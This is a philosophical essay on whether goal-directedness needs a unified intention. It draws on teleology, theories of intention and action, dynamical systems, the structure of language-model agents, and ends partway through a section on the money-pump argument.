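# Goal-directedness without a unified intention in AI systems and other dynamical systems

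## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A bacterium that swims towards sugar achieves an end, but few people would say that it intends to. *Escherichia coli*, for example, swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles on the spot, then sets off again in a random direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration around it is rising, so runs towards the sugar last longer and the cell drifts towards the source. It still drifts there if something knocks it off course or an experimenter moves it.

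A system is goal-directed in a minimal sense if it is disposed to reach or maintain some end across varied starting points and disturbances. The dispute is over whether having a goal requires more than this, in particular whether something in the system must intend the end. Ant colonies find short routes to food, people act out of habit, and AI systems built on language models finish long jobs. It is not obvious that any of these cases involves a *unified intention*, meaning one that fits the system's other ends, lasts over time, holds across situations and belongs to a single bearer.

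### Three answers

One answer is that goals require intentions. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes this view using a taxonomy that the philosopher Ernest Nagel published in 1977. The standard case is a person who consciously pursues something she has in mind. Woodfield, who defended the view in 1976, extended it to any process that arises from an inner state suitably like wanting. An advantage of the view is that the person's present intention causes the action, so no future event has to cause an earlier one. Nagel objected that the view leaves out too much. A tadpole reliably develops into a frog, and he saw nothing in its genetic material that resembles a desire or a belief.

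Nagel located goals in a system's dynamics, the way its condition changes over time. On his account, a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organised, whether it is a person, a tadpole or a machine. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) gives a more mathematical version, in which a goal is a "far-from-equilibrium attractor", roughly a condition that the system keeps returning to and that takes a steady supply of energy to maintain, as a living cell's does. Okasha's main objection to accounts that look only at behaviour is that the same behaviour fits too many goals. The bacterium's drift fits the goal of reaching sugar, but also those of feeding and of staying alive. Another problem is that a salmon swimming home to a dried-up stream seems to have a goal, even though the end state that should define that goal no longer exists.

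The remaining answer is that goals are a way of describing behaviour. Okasha takes seriously the idea that a firefly's mating display and a tadpole's metamorphosis share only the reaction they provoke in human observers, who see purpose easily and from an early age. Some who hold this view want to remove talk of goals from science, while others would keep it because it is useful. The best-known position of the second kind is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we treat a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and check whether the resulting predictions are correct. Dennett sees no sharp line between really having such states and behaving as if one had them.

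A description can still be a bad one if it makes a system harder to understand. Experiments show that the spider *Portia* detours around obstacles by following a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. Its routes look planned, but anyone who credited it with a plan would understand it less well. For AI, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) proposes that goals need not be intrinsic properties of agents, and that researchers should study how goal-directed behaviour emerges from an agent's interaction with its environment. This proposal is close to Heylighen's view, so the answers overlap more than their labels suggest.

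### Goals, teleology, intention and intentionality

A *goal* is the end that a goal-directed system reaches or maintains. *Goal-directedness*, an entry in Principia Cybernetica Web's online encyclopedia of control systems, defines goals as states of affairs that such systems "try to achieve and maintain" despite obstacles. "Try" describes what minds do, so a definition that is neutral between the three answers has to use "tend" instead.

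In *Teleology*, Tugby (2024) explains the two features usually taken as evidence of a goal. A system has *plasticity* if it can reach the end by different routes or from different starting positions. It has *persistence* if it compensates for disturbances along the way. Both come in degrees, and both can be tested by putting the system in varied situations and seeing whether its behaviour changes so as to reach the supposed goal.

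Having a goal differs from having a function. A coat peg has a function but no goal, since it does nothing by itself. Even when a behaviour has both, its goal can differ from its function. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day in a way that keeps the light around them fairly constant. Okasha thinks natural selection probably favoured this behaviour for a benefit that goes along with light, such as escape from predators.

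*Teleology*, from the Greek *telos*, "end", is the explanation of a thing or process by the end it serves or tends towards. The word also means the property that makes such an explanation apt. "Bees huddle together in order to keep warm" is a teleological explanation. Since the warmth comes after the huddling, critics have suspected that such explanations require the future to cause the past. Tugby replies that a knife is for cutting even if nobody ever cuts anything with it. Since the end need never come about, Tugby argues, the explanation must at least partly concern what the knife is like now.

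Another suspicion is that people who use teleological explanations see the work of a mind where there is none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) lists this as one of the biologist Ernst Mayr's four reasons why teleology remains controversial, and describes a large family of theories that explain biological ends without referring to minds. *A Matter of Time* (2026) warns against treating goal-directedness as conscious intention, and equally against reducing it to a target that a designer assigns from outside.

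An *intention* is a state of being committed to doing something, and it guides planning and action. It is more than a wish. A farmer can want rain tomorrow but cannot intend it. What she can intend is to irrigate the field, and once she does, she stops weighing the alternatives and starts looking for a pump. (Philosophers disagree about what this commitment consists in.)

*Intentionality*, unlike intention, is the property of being about something. The farmer's belief that the river is low has intentionality because it is about the river, but it does not commit her to doing anything. Her intention to irrigate also has intentionality, because it is about the field. The adjective "intentional" can refer to either intention or intentionality. In Dennett's "intentional stance" it has the wider sense, which includes beliefs and desires.

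The difference leaves room for a middle position on goals. Okasha thinks the most promising defence of real goals appeals to an inner representation of the end that helps cause the behaviour and need not be conscious. Such a state would be about the end, but it might not also be a commitment to it.

### A marble in a bowl

A *dynamical system* is anything that one can describe by a *state* and a rule for how the state changes. For a marble that rolls back and forth along one line through the middle of a bowl, the state is two numbers: the distance *x* from the lowest point and the velocity *v*. Position alone would not do, because a marble that passes the bottom at speed and a marble that rests there go on to do different things. For small displacements, and leaving out the marble's spin, the rule is:

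d*x*/d*t* = *v*

d*v*/d*t* = −(*k*/*m*)*x* − (*c*/*m*)*v*

Here *m* is the mass, *k* the strength of the pull back towards the bottom, and *c* the friction. A *trajectory* is the path the state follows over time. The marble's energy, ½*mv*² + ½*kx*², falls at the rate *cv*², so it falls whenever the marble moves. The marble cannot stop for good part-way up the side, because the slope would set it moving again. Every trajectory under this rule therefore approaches *x* = 0, *v* = 0.

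That resting state is an *attractor*, a state or set of states on which trajectories from a surrounding region converge. The region is the attractor's *basin*. In a real bowl, the basin includes every state from which the marble does not go over the rim, so the marble comes back after a gentle flick but not after a hard one. An egg box has an attractor in each hollow, and the marble's starting state determines where it settles. Without friction there would be no attractor, because the marble would roll back and forth forever.

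Once the marble has come to rest, you can't tell from its final state where it started. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, considers this loss of information characteristic of goal-directed behaviour in general. Her example is a football that can start anywhere in the stadium and ends up in the goal. She infers from the loss of information that goal-directed behaviour always involves an open subsystem whose entropy (roughly, the spread of states it might be in) decreases over time.

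The rule need not be deterministic. If someone keeps shaking the bowl at random, the present state determines only the probability of each possible next state. If the shaking is moderate, the marble spends most of its time near the bottom but never settles there.

### How a language model generates text

A language model is a dynamical system of this random kind. It works on *tokens*, pieces of text generally longer than a character and shorter than a word, from a fixed vocabulary of around 100,000. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow, 2026) describes the cycle. The model takes in the text so far, the *context*, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the context, and repeats the computation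 on the longer text. The process stops when the software draws a special token that marks the end.

If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, softmax gives it the probability exp(*z*ᵢ/τ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/τ) over all tokens *j*, where τ is the *temperature*, which the user can choose. Suppose the text so far is "The bacterium swam towards the" and the only possible next tokens are "sugar", with a score of 2, and "light", with a score of 1. The probability of "sugar" is then 73% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2.

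The state of this system is the context, and the trajectory is the growing text. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) described sentences as trajectories in this sense. When the text outgrows the context window, which in some models holds about a million tokens, the oldest tokens drop out. The *weights*, the learned numbers that govern the computation, stay the same. The weights and the tokens in the window determine everything the network computes at a given step. So if a model keeps to a plan over a thousand tokens, the network has to be able to recover the plan from the context at every step, whether or not the text states it.

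The randomness enters when a token is drawn. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats the source of randomness as a separate part that supplies a number between 0 and 1. Given that number, the choice of token is deterministic, so the same prompt with the same numbers yields the same text. With new numbers, a different token may be chosen early on, which changes the context and therefore the probabilities of later tokens, so two runs can produce very different texts. Software can avoid this randomness by always taking the top-scoring token, but *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) calls randomness essential to language generation and criticizes an earlier theoretical model for leaving it out.

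### Weights, instance, character and agent

People say "the model" for several different things, and a claim about goals may be true of one and false of another.

Training produces the weights. The model first learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and is then trained further on human feedback. The weights are a large file that does nothing while stored on a disk, and one set of weights can serve many conversations at once.

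An *instance* is one running copy of the weights processing some context. A single conversation may use several instances. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, quote the philosopher Jonathan Birch's observation that ten exchanges with a chatbot may run on ten implementations in ten data centres. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes that users talk to a virtual entity bound to the conversation's memory thread, and argues that they talk to neither the abstract model nor the hardware instance.

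A *character*, in Keeling and Street's sense, is a person-like thing that a model simulates and that at least appears to have stable dispositions. A line such as "You are a helpful assistant" at the start of the context can specify a character, and a model may also have a default one from its later training. But according to the AI researcher Shanahan, a model can role-play a whole distribution of characters at the same time. Birch thinks the lasting companion that users seem to meet is an illusion. Keeling and Street reply that a character may plausibly have a mind and persist, because it arises in the exchange between user and model and so does not depend on any one instance.

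An *agent* is a system that runs a language model in a loop with tools and memory. Some of the model's output tokens are commands to search the web or run a program, for example. The surrounding software carries out these commands and adds the results to the context. It can also save notes to a file and add them back to the context days later. The agent's state includes the files and whatever part of the world the tools reach.

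Suppose an airline's AI agent spends an hour finding a stranded passenger another flight. Saying that "the model" had the goal of finding her a flight doesn't specify what had that goal, if anything did. The candidates include the weights, which are the same file as before she wrote; the instances, several of which may have taken turns; the character, a courteous clerk; the instruction to rebook her, which is a few lines of text; and the whole agent, including its tools, which is the only one of these that can issue a ticket. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports a division into six framings of an AI self, which include two further candidates, the collective and the lineage.

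### Five test cases

Five systems together illustrate most of the points in dispute. One is the thermostat, whose *set point* is the value it compares its measurements with.

| System | End | After a disturbance | Point in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Rest at the lowest point | It rolls back, unless it has left the bowl | Simple physical law accounts for the return |
| Thermostat with a heater | A room temperature near the set point | The heater switches on or off | A person chose the set point |
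| Bacterium | A place with more sugar | It resumes its drift | It is alive but has no nervous system |
| Ant colony | Food in the nest by a short route | Traffic shifts to another path | No single ant needs to know the route |
| Language-model agent | A finished task | It issues a different command when one fails | It can write down a plan, and its parts are several |

Experts disagree about even the simplest entry, the marble. Nagel thought it plainly had no goal, so he added a condition to his account to exclude it. Tugby raises the option of counting it as goal-directed to a low degree, since it returns to the bottom, but only after a narrow range of disturbances.

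## How philosophers separate teleology from conscious intention

Aristotle, Kant and the biologists who used the word "teleonomy" each found a way to talk about ends in nature without attributing intentions to it. Other philosophers think such talk is fundamentally a comparison with people.

### Aristotle and Kant on ends in nature

In *Physics* II.8, Aristotle considers the suggestion that front teeth come up sharp and back teeth broad by coincidence, and that animals with well-placed teeth survived. He answers that teeth come up this way always or nearly always, whereas coincidences are rare. He assumes that whatever is not a coincidence is for an end, so he concludes that teeth grow this way for an end. He thinks the same is true when swallows build nests, spiders make webs and plants send roots down for food, though none of them deliberates.

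Aristotle thinks it absurd to say there is no purpose where nobody deliberates, because skilled work involves no deliberation either. Elsewhere he observes that nobody who can write stops to work out how to form each letter. If the art of shipbuilding were in the timber, he argues, the timber would turn into ships naturally, by the same steps a shipbuilder follows. His closest comparison for nature is a doctor who treats himself, because the skill and the body it works on belong to the same person.

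This is a good argument that acting for an end doesn't require deliberation, but it doesn't show that intention is unnecessary. A shipwright who no longer has to think about each joint still intends to build a ship. The inference from regularity is weaker. A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom every time, and natural selection can explain how teeth are neither a coincidence nor anyone's plan. Later writers kept the idea that an end can belong to a thing's own nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with Plato, for whom a divine craftsman made living things and the good they aim at lies outside them. For Aristotle, the source and the end of an organism's development are both in the organism.

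Kant was more cautious. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he observes that a tree produces other trees, builds up its own substance as it grows, and feeds its leaves while the leaves feed it. Its parts therefore produce and maintain one another. One wheel of a watch moves another but does not make it, and a broken watch does not mend itself. Kant thought that human beings could make sense of a thing like the tree only by judging it as if an idea of the whole had guided the arrangement of the parts. He meant this as a principle for investigating nature. An anatomist who follows it asks what each part is for, but she isn't entitled to assert that a designer had the idea.

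Kant did not think we could stop judging organisms this way. On the encyclopedia's reading, he thought the limits of our own faculties make us see them as purposive. Progress in biology has made part of his case look weaker. He thought it absurd to hope that anyone would explain even a blade of grass by mechanical laws alone, but biochemistry has since explained much of how grass grows. It is unclear whether biologists could have found those explanations without asking what the parts were for.

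### Teleonomy

By the middle of the twentieth century, some biologists avoided describing behavior in terms of ends. They would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore *to* lay them. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh thought this avoidance was based on a mistake, and in 1958 he proposed the word *teleonomic* for end-directed systems.

Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, reconstructs Pittendrigh's reasoning. Pittendrigh believed that a teleological explanation makes the end a cause in the ordinary sense. The end could be such a cause only if the future state acted backwards in time or if an agent's representation of it did the causing. He wanted neither in biology. But one can recognize and describe a process as directed at an end without any view about what causes it. Hennig adds two reasons for separating description from explanation. Biologists have to identify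 an adaptation before they can explain it by natural selection, and if an explanation turns out to be wrong, they can keep a description that didn't depend on it.

Pittendrigh was unfair to Aristotle, who distinguished the end of a process from the cause that starts it. The psychologist Floyd Allport had also used the word "teleonomic" before Pittendrigh did. In 1937 he used it to describe what a person habitually tries to do, without assuming that a "trait" inside the person causes this behavior.

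Ernst Mayr took over the word "teleonomic" and changed its meaning. He compared two sentences: the wood thrush migrates in the fall *in order to* escape bad weather and food shortages, and the wood thrush migrates in the fall *and thereby* escapes them. The second sentence leaves out why the thrush migrates. Mayr thought a program governs the migration and explains it. By "program" he meant coded instructions, mainly in the DNA, some of which learning can modify. The program exists before the bird sets off, so the explanation doesn't require a future event to cause the migration. Mayr reserved "purposive" for behaviour in which the animal itself represents the goal and acts to attain it, which he thought was common in mammals and birds.

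Nagel objected that the knee reflex is programmed but has no goal. Okasha considers the genetic program at best a metaphor, because gene expression depends heavily on the environment and the genome is not a fixed store of instructions. Both objections count against Mayr's explanation of why some processes are end-directed, but Pittendrigh offered no such explanation. His more modest claim is enough to let us say that the turtle comes ashore to lay its eggs, whether or not it intends to.

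### What an intention adds

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to it, understood as a request for the agent's reason. The question does not apply if the agent can truthfully answer "I didn't know I was doing that". A man sawing a plank may not know that it belongs to Smith. He is then intentionally sawing a plank but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank, although the movements are the same. He also knows, without having to watch himself, that he is sawing, whereas he might have to notice that his foot is tapping.

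Another of Anscombe's examples is a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. An intention is like the shopping list, because it sets a standard that the action can fail to meet.

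Donald Davidson thought Anscombe required too much knowledge for intentional action. Someone who presses hard on a stack of carbon paper, hoping to make ten copies, may doubt that the marks are reaching the bottom sheet. If they are, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it.

Someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet act for a different reason. Davidson's main contribution was to argue, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), that the difference between having a reason and acting for it is causal. A woman might know that a phone call would please her brother, and want to please him, but ring him only because she needs money. On his account, her desire for money, together with her belief that her brother might lend her some, caused the call. One entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this causal view of explanations by reasons dominant, while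 another reports increasing worries about its assumptions, such as that actions are events.

Davidson himself later found a difficulty, which is that a desire and a belief can cause the very movement they give a reason for without making it intentional. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens, but he does not let go intentionally. For the movement to be intentional, the desire and belief have to cause it in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying what that way is.

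An intention can also exist long before the action does. Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argued that an intention is more than a strong desire: it is a commitment that forms part of a plan. Suppose you could stop at either of two bookshops on the way home and you like them equally. Your desires leave it open where you will go, so you have to decide. Like the farmer who has settled on irrigating her field, you then turn from weighing the options to working out the means, and you turn down an invitation that would make the stop impossible. A desire is one influence on what you do, whereas an intention will control it when the time comes, unless you reconsider. (Bratman also held that intentions ought to be consistent with one another and fairly stable.)

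A bacterium seems to satisfy none of these accounts. It has no reasons to give, probably no beliefs or desires, and no plan that reaching the sugar could be part of.

### Frankfurt's spider

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt asked how what an agent does differs from what merely happens to him. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* gives Davidson's answer as intention, or the reasons that justify the action. Frankfurt objected with the example of a spider, which moves its legs when it walks along the ground. If a boy ties strings to the legs and works them in the same pattern, the legs move but the spider does not move them. Frankfurt thinks this is the same contrast as that between a person who raises her arm and a person whose arm someone else lifts. If so, the contrast can't be explained by anything that spiders lack.

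Frankfurt explains action by *guidance*. He calls a movement purposive if its course adjusts to make up for interference. Your pupils widen when the light fades, and that movement has a purpose, but you do not guide it. An action is a purposive movement guided by the creature itself rather than by a mechanism inside it. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* explains that this is an alternative to causal theories because it depends on whether the agent controls the movement, not on what caused it. Frankfurt's example is a driver who coasts downhill, satisfied with his speed and direction. He does nothing, but he is ready to brake or steer, so the car is under his guidance.

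Frankfurt's term "intentional movement" can mislead, because it covers any purposive movement that a creature guides, including the spider's walk. He distinguishes this from intentional action, which is what an agent *intends* to do, and says that not all actions are intentional in that sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists the spider's goal-directed activity as a level distinct from both involuntary behaviour and intentional action.

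The lecture objects to Frankfurt that spiders may have intentions, and refers its audience to a survey of research on spider cognition. The simple rule behind *Portia*'s detours shows that impressive routes are poor evidence of planning, but it does not settle the question for all spiders. If spiders turn out to plan, a simpler animal might serve Frankfurt's purpose.

A different gap in Frankfurt's account would trouble me more if he meant the spider example to support a whole theory. Mechanisms adjust the spider's legs as well as a person's pupils. Frankfurt holds that nonhuman animals, as whole creatures, can also guide their movements, but he does not spell out when the whole creature is guiding a movement.

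### Four properties that come apart

"The fox is after the hens" might mean that the fox tends to end up where the hens are. It might also mean that something in the fox represents catching them, that the fox is committed to catching them, or that it is conscious of this aim. People often slip from one of these meanings to another.

A system can tend towards an end without representing it. *E. coli* compares the present sugar concentration with a chemical trace of the concentration a few seconds ago. It can drift towards the sugar without representing where the sugar is. Okasha mentions a biologist who credits single cells with "knowledge" of their environment, but even if the bacterium does represent its surroundings, it need not represent the end.

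A creature can represent an end without being committed to it. A woman who can't decide whether to give up smoking may think about the packet of cigarettes in the kitchen and find herself drifting towards it. The thought of a cigarette helps to move her, but she has not decided to smoke.

A person can be committed to an end without being conscious of it. Someone who intends to fly to Lisbon on Friday still intends to while she is in dreamless sleep, and she would confirm it if you woke her. Philosophers disagree more about whether people also have intentions they would sincerely deny. By Anscombe's test, someone who did what such an intention prescribes without being aware of doing it would not be doing it intentionally.

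The four properties are not cumulative. The farmer who wants rain but cannot intend it represents the end and is conscious of it, yet does nothing that tends to bring it about. So evidence for one property is not automatically evidence for the others. A spider's walk shows that the spider tends towards some place and adjusts its course on the way, but the walk alone does not show whether the spider represents the place.

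### The argument that mindless teleology is metaphor

Hobbes ridiculed the scholastics for explaining the fall of a stone by its "endeavour to be below", as if stones had desires. A more careful version of his complaint covers everything without a mind:

1. An end explains behaviour only if something represents it as to be achieved.
2. Only minds represent anything as to be achieved.
3. Therefore talk of ends where there is no mind is metaphor.

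The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses *teleomentalism* for views that take psychological purposes as the model for biological ones. Woodfield's *Teleology* (1976) is a book-length treatment of the approach that covers descriptions of people, animals and machines. His position is milder than the argument's conclusion because he allows inner states that are merely like wanting, and an extended use of a word can still be literally true. *Final Causes* suggests more bluntly that saying one thing occurred for the sake of another basically means that a being with forethought wanted the second and produced the first as a means to it.

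The best reason to think that an end must be represented is that ends often fail to come about, as with the knife that never cuts anything. *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) gives the case of a foetus that dies in an accident, so that the later state it was developing towards never exists and cannot cause anything. Something else must explain the development, and a representation of the end is an obvious candidate. A representation would also help to settle which of several possible goals the behaviour has.

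The philosopher Larry Wright's analysis provides another candidate. As the encyclopedia states it, a thing has a function if it is there because of what it does, and if what it does results from its being there. Huddling keeps bees warm, and bees may huddle today because huddling kept earlier bees warm. The past warmth did exist, so it can help explain the behaviour even if nothing represents it.

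Bennett offers another reply in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. Mentioning a goal adds nothing to the explanation of how a thermostat keeps a room close to 68 degrees, because a single mechanism closes its switch at 66 degrees and opens it at 70. An animal that gets food by digging, climbing or chasing may be different. If no single mechanism explains all these behaviors, what they share is that each leads to food, and a list of mechanisms would miss this. Bennett treats desires and intentions as kinds of goal, which reverses Woodfield's order. He does require that the animal "register" its situation, a broader notion than belief, and a defender of the argument could call this representation. But an animal can register that digging would yield food without representing food as something to be achieved.

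Even if these replies fail, the premise is only about when ends *explain* behaviour. Pittendrigh's distinction would still hold, and descriptions of behaviour as directed at an end could still be true.

The claim that only minds represent ends depends on what counts as a mind. Davidson argued that creatures without language have no beliefs or desires, which would make "the dog is digging for its bone" a metaphor. Okasha gives little weight to such armchair arguments, because humans and other animals share an evolutionary history and much of their neurophysiology. Piping plovers, for example, pretend to have a broken wing when a predator comes near their young, and vary the display with the predator's position and movement. The researcher Carolyn Ristau argues that the best explanation is that the plover wants to lead the intruder away. The ethologist David McFarland, by contrast, apparently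 did not believe in mental representation at all, and concluded that even human behaviour is not really goal-directed.

Cognitive scientists also attribute representations to *parts* of organisms, without supposing that the parts are conscious. A system can produce goal-directed behaviour by comparing an inner state that stands for the goal with its actual condition, then changing the condition. If that is enough for a mind, a great many things have minds and the argument excludes very little; otherwise, the premise looks false. The inner state works more like Anscombe's shopping list than like the map to which a defender might compare it. A map shows a town without directing anyone to go there, whereas this system changes the world when the world doesn't match the state.

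Representation can be defined too broadly, though. The philosopher Robert Koons holds that any causal power is in a sense "about" its effects. Kodaj replies that an electron's power to repel other electrons would then count as teleological, although the electron does not repel them for the sake of anything and has no better or worse ways of doing it.

Someone who accepts both premises might still resist the word "metaphor". People who regard biological teleology as metaphorical typically think that biology could drop it without essential change. Mayr's thrush example tests whether it could. If describing one mechanism explains what "and thereby" leaves unexplained, as it does for Bennett's thermostat, then the talk of ends was dispensable. But if thrushes reach the south by varied means that have only their result in common, a description that doesn't mention the end leaves out something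 true.

An analysis like Woodfield's may also be limited in what it can establish. Millikan, a philosopher who works on biological functions, points out that Woodfield set out to find the conditions for applying sentences with phrases such as "in order to". We may learn these sentences from people who want things, but that would be a fact about how we acquired the phrase, and it might still apply to turtles even if they don't want anything.

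Kodaj poses a dilemma for those who believe in natural ends. Either seeds literally have wills, which hardly any of them think, or seeds only resemble agents, in which case believers must explain how. Woodfield's analogy with wanting needs the same explanation. The resemblance might lie in an inner representation, or in persistence and plasticity, but either can be described without mentioning wanting, and doing so makes the comparison with minds unnecessary.

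## What makes an intention unified, and whether pursuing a goal requires it

People have intentions if anything does, but their intentions are often badly organised. People forget them, abandon them, or form new ones that get in the way of the old. So we should check how unified human intentions are before treating a lack of unity as evidence that a bacterium or a language-model agent has no goals.

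### Four kinds of unity

A woman intends to go to her sister's wedding in Leeds in June and to run a marathon in Berlin. The two events are on the same day, and although she knows both dates, she has never noticed the clash. For months she trains for the race and helps plan the wedding, wherever she is. Each intention lasts, holds across situations and is entirely hers, but the two do not *fit together*.

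A man decides in January to learn Portuguese. This fits his other plans, and he practises on the bus, at home and in his lunch break. By March he has lost interest. He still had an intention until then, even though it did not last.

Another man has been a vegetarian for ten years, except that he eats lamb at his mother's every Sunday. He never decided to make an exception. His intention has lasted much longer than the language learner's, but it does not *hold across situations*. A stricter test is whether an intention stays the same when the same situation is repeated. If a woman orders tea on some mornings and coffee on others, and nothing explains the difference, her end seems to vary between trials, although one could also say that her end is always a hot drink. Varying results are not enough to show that the end varies, because a darts player may aim at the bullseye every time and still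 scatter her darts around it.

Four nurses take turns keeping a patient's blood pressure within safe limits for a day and a night. Their goal stays the same whatever the patient does, and it conflicts with no other goal on the ward. But unless the ward itself counts as a group agent, the goal has no single bearer, because each nurse goes home after her shift.

In each case someone pursues a goal. The nurses may well achieve theirs completely, but the runner will have to miss either the race or the wedding.

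### What plans do for people with limited time

Bratman (2017) says in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* that almost everything people do intentionally belongs to some longer planned activity. Suppose a woman decides in May to spend a week in Lisbon in September. She has neither the time nor the information to settle everything at once, so her plan is partial. It settles where she will be and when, but not how she will get there. Bratman thinks several norms apply to a plan like this and explain why planning is useful.

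*Means-end coherence* requires her to fill in the plan as the need arises. She can leave the flight unbooked in May, but she must book it before the seats sell out. *Consistency* requires that she could carry out all her plans together if her beliefs were true. So her plan rules out a job interview in Leeds that week, just as the plan to stop at a bookshop ruled out an invitation. The *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* calls this a "filter of admissibility". The runner's two intentions violate another norm it lists, *agglomerativity*, under which someone who intends each of two things should be able to intend both together.

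*Stability* requires her not to reopen the question without a good reason. If she reconsidered the Lisbon trip every evening, she would lose the time that deciding in May was supposed to save, and a friend who had arranged to meet her there could not rely on her. Bratman emphasises that people usually keep to a plan without deliberating about whether to do so. They have habits of reconsidering in some circumstances and not others. An agent with unlimited time and attention could work out the best action afresh at every moment, and would have less need for stable plans.

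These norms do not apply to desires. According to Metapsychology's review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, someone can desire two incompatible things but cannot intend to obtain both. This "cannot" is best read as a norm, since the runner appears to intend two incompatible things, and she can break the norm only by having both intentions.

Intending an end takes a little means-end coherence, but much less than Bratman's norms demand. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* describes a minimal requirement: if you are committed to an end and some means is clearly necessary, you must adopt the means or give up the end. Someone who knows she needs a ticket to reach Lisbon and calmly refuses ever to get one probably doesn't intend to go.

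Bratman first justified the norms by their usefulness. But a generally useful norm may not be useful on a given occasion, and it is then unclear why anyone should follow it. His later answer appeals to self-governance. According to Metapsychology, he thinks that if a woman's intentions are inconsistent, there is no "her" that her actions express. Christine Korsgaard bases a theory of action on a similar idea.

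### Korsgaard on acting as a whole

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that action itself requires unity:

1. A movement is an action only if it is attributable to the agent as a whole, and not merely to something in her or acting on her.
2. If a desire simply makes her move, as a cramp might, the movement is attributable to the desire.
3. So for her to act, there must be something that counts as *her* choosing which desire to act on.
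4. Only a principle that organises her parts into a whole can make this so.
5. Therefore action requires a unified agent.

Korsgaard borrows Plato's comparison of a person to a city. Sparta goes to war with Athens only when its citizens and officials act as its constitution lays down, not whenever a Spartan attacks an Athenian. She thinks the principles of practical reason are a person's constitution.

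The argument also extends over time. Korsgaard says that a reason has to be general, meaning it would apply again in relevantly similar circumstances. If someone's reason for each choice applied only to that choice, nothing would distinguish her from a series of impulses. Korsgaard thinks people make themselves unified by choosing on general principles, and she doesn't assume they are unified beforehand.

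Her example of someone who fails at this is Jeremy, a student who achieves almost nothing he sets out to do. He sits down to study for an exam but is restless, so he goes for a walk. He sees a book in a shop window and goes in, but before he finds it he meets a friend, who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without drinking anything, in too much pain to study.

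Jeremy's example vividly shows why unity is useful. It is less convincing as an argument that unity is *necessary* for pursuing a goal, because Jeremy pursues several goals, though none lasts long enough for him to achieve much. While he wants the book, he walks into the shop and looks for it, and he would presumably have gone around a customer who stood in his way.

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) describes a more radical case, the *wanton*, who has desires but does not care which one moves him to act. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts, each of whom wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. One wants to act on his desire to refrain, and feels defeated when he takes the drug instead. The other is a wanton and has no such preference. Frankfurt allows that a wanton can reason well about how to get what he wants. He might find a dealer, borrow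 the money and change his route to avoid the police, which shows more persistence and plasticity than most goal-directed systems do. Korsgaard can reply that the craving does all this and the man does not. But then something in him has a goal even though he is not unified, and her conclusion is only about whose goal it is.

Weakness of will is a harder case for Korsgaard. Suppose a man resolves to stop smoking, but a week later he checks that the shop is open and goes out to buy cigarettes, thinking he is making a mistake. We still hold him responsible, and by Anscombe's test he acts intentionally, since he can tell us why he is going to the shop. If attributable action required complete unity, this would not be his action. Korsgaard accepts that actions can be defective and that agents can be unified to different degrees. That is a sensible view of the smoker, but it means that someone can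 act, and pursue a goal, while far from unified.

Small children lack unity in another way. A two-year-old who wants a biscuit may push a chair to the counter, climb up and try again when she slips, but she will forget the biscuit if a dog comes in. Frankfurt counts very young children as wantons, along with all nonhuman animals that have desires. Korsgaard thinks animals do act, because their instincts serve as principles that unify them without their choosing. If she says something similar about the child, she can keep her premise that action requires a unified agent. But any healthy animal has that kind of unity, which is much less than having ends that fit together and last.

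The argument therefore supports a modest version of one of the four kinds of unity. A movement is the child's own only if she moves as one creature. The example of the nurses shows that a goal in the minimal sense doesn't require even that.

### The money pump

Another argument for unity is that an agent with inconsistent preferences will lose things it cares about. This argument doesn't depend on what makes an action someone's own.

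Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also prefers more money to less, but it will pay one unit of money to swap any of these items for one it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader makes it three offers.

| Offer | The agent gives up | It receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | C | 1 |
| Second | C | B | 2 |
| Third | B | A | 3 |

After three swaps, the agent holds what it started with but has lost 3 units of money. The trader can then repeat the swaps, so philosophers call the arrangement a *money pump*.

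The agent has done badly by its own standards, since it would rather have A and the money than A alone. But this doesn't show that the agent had no goals. The money pump works only because the agent wants C enough to pay for it, then B, then A, so it couldn't work on something that wants nothing, such as a rock.

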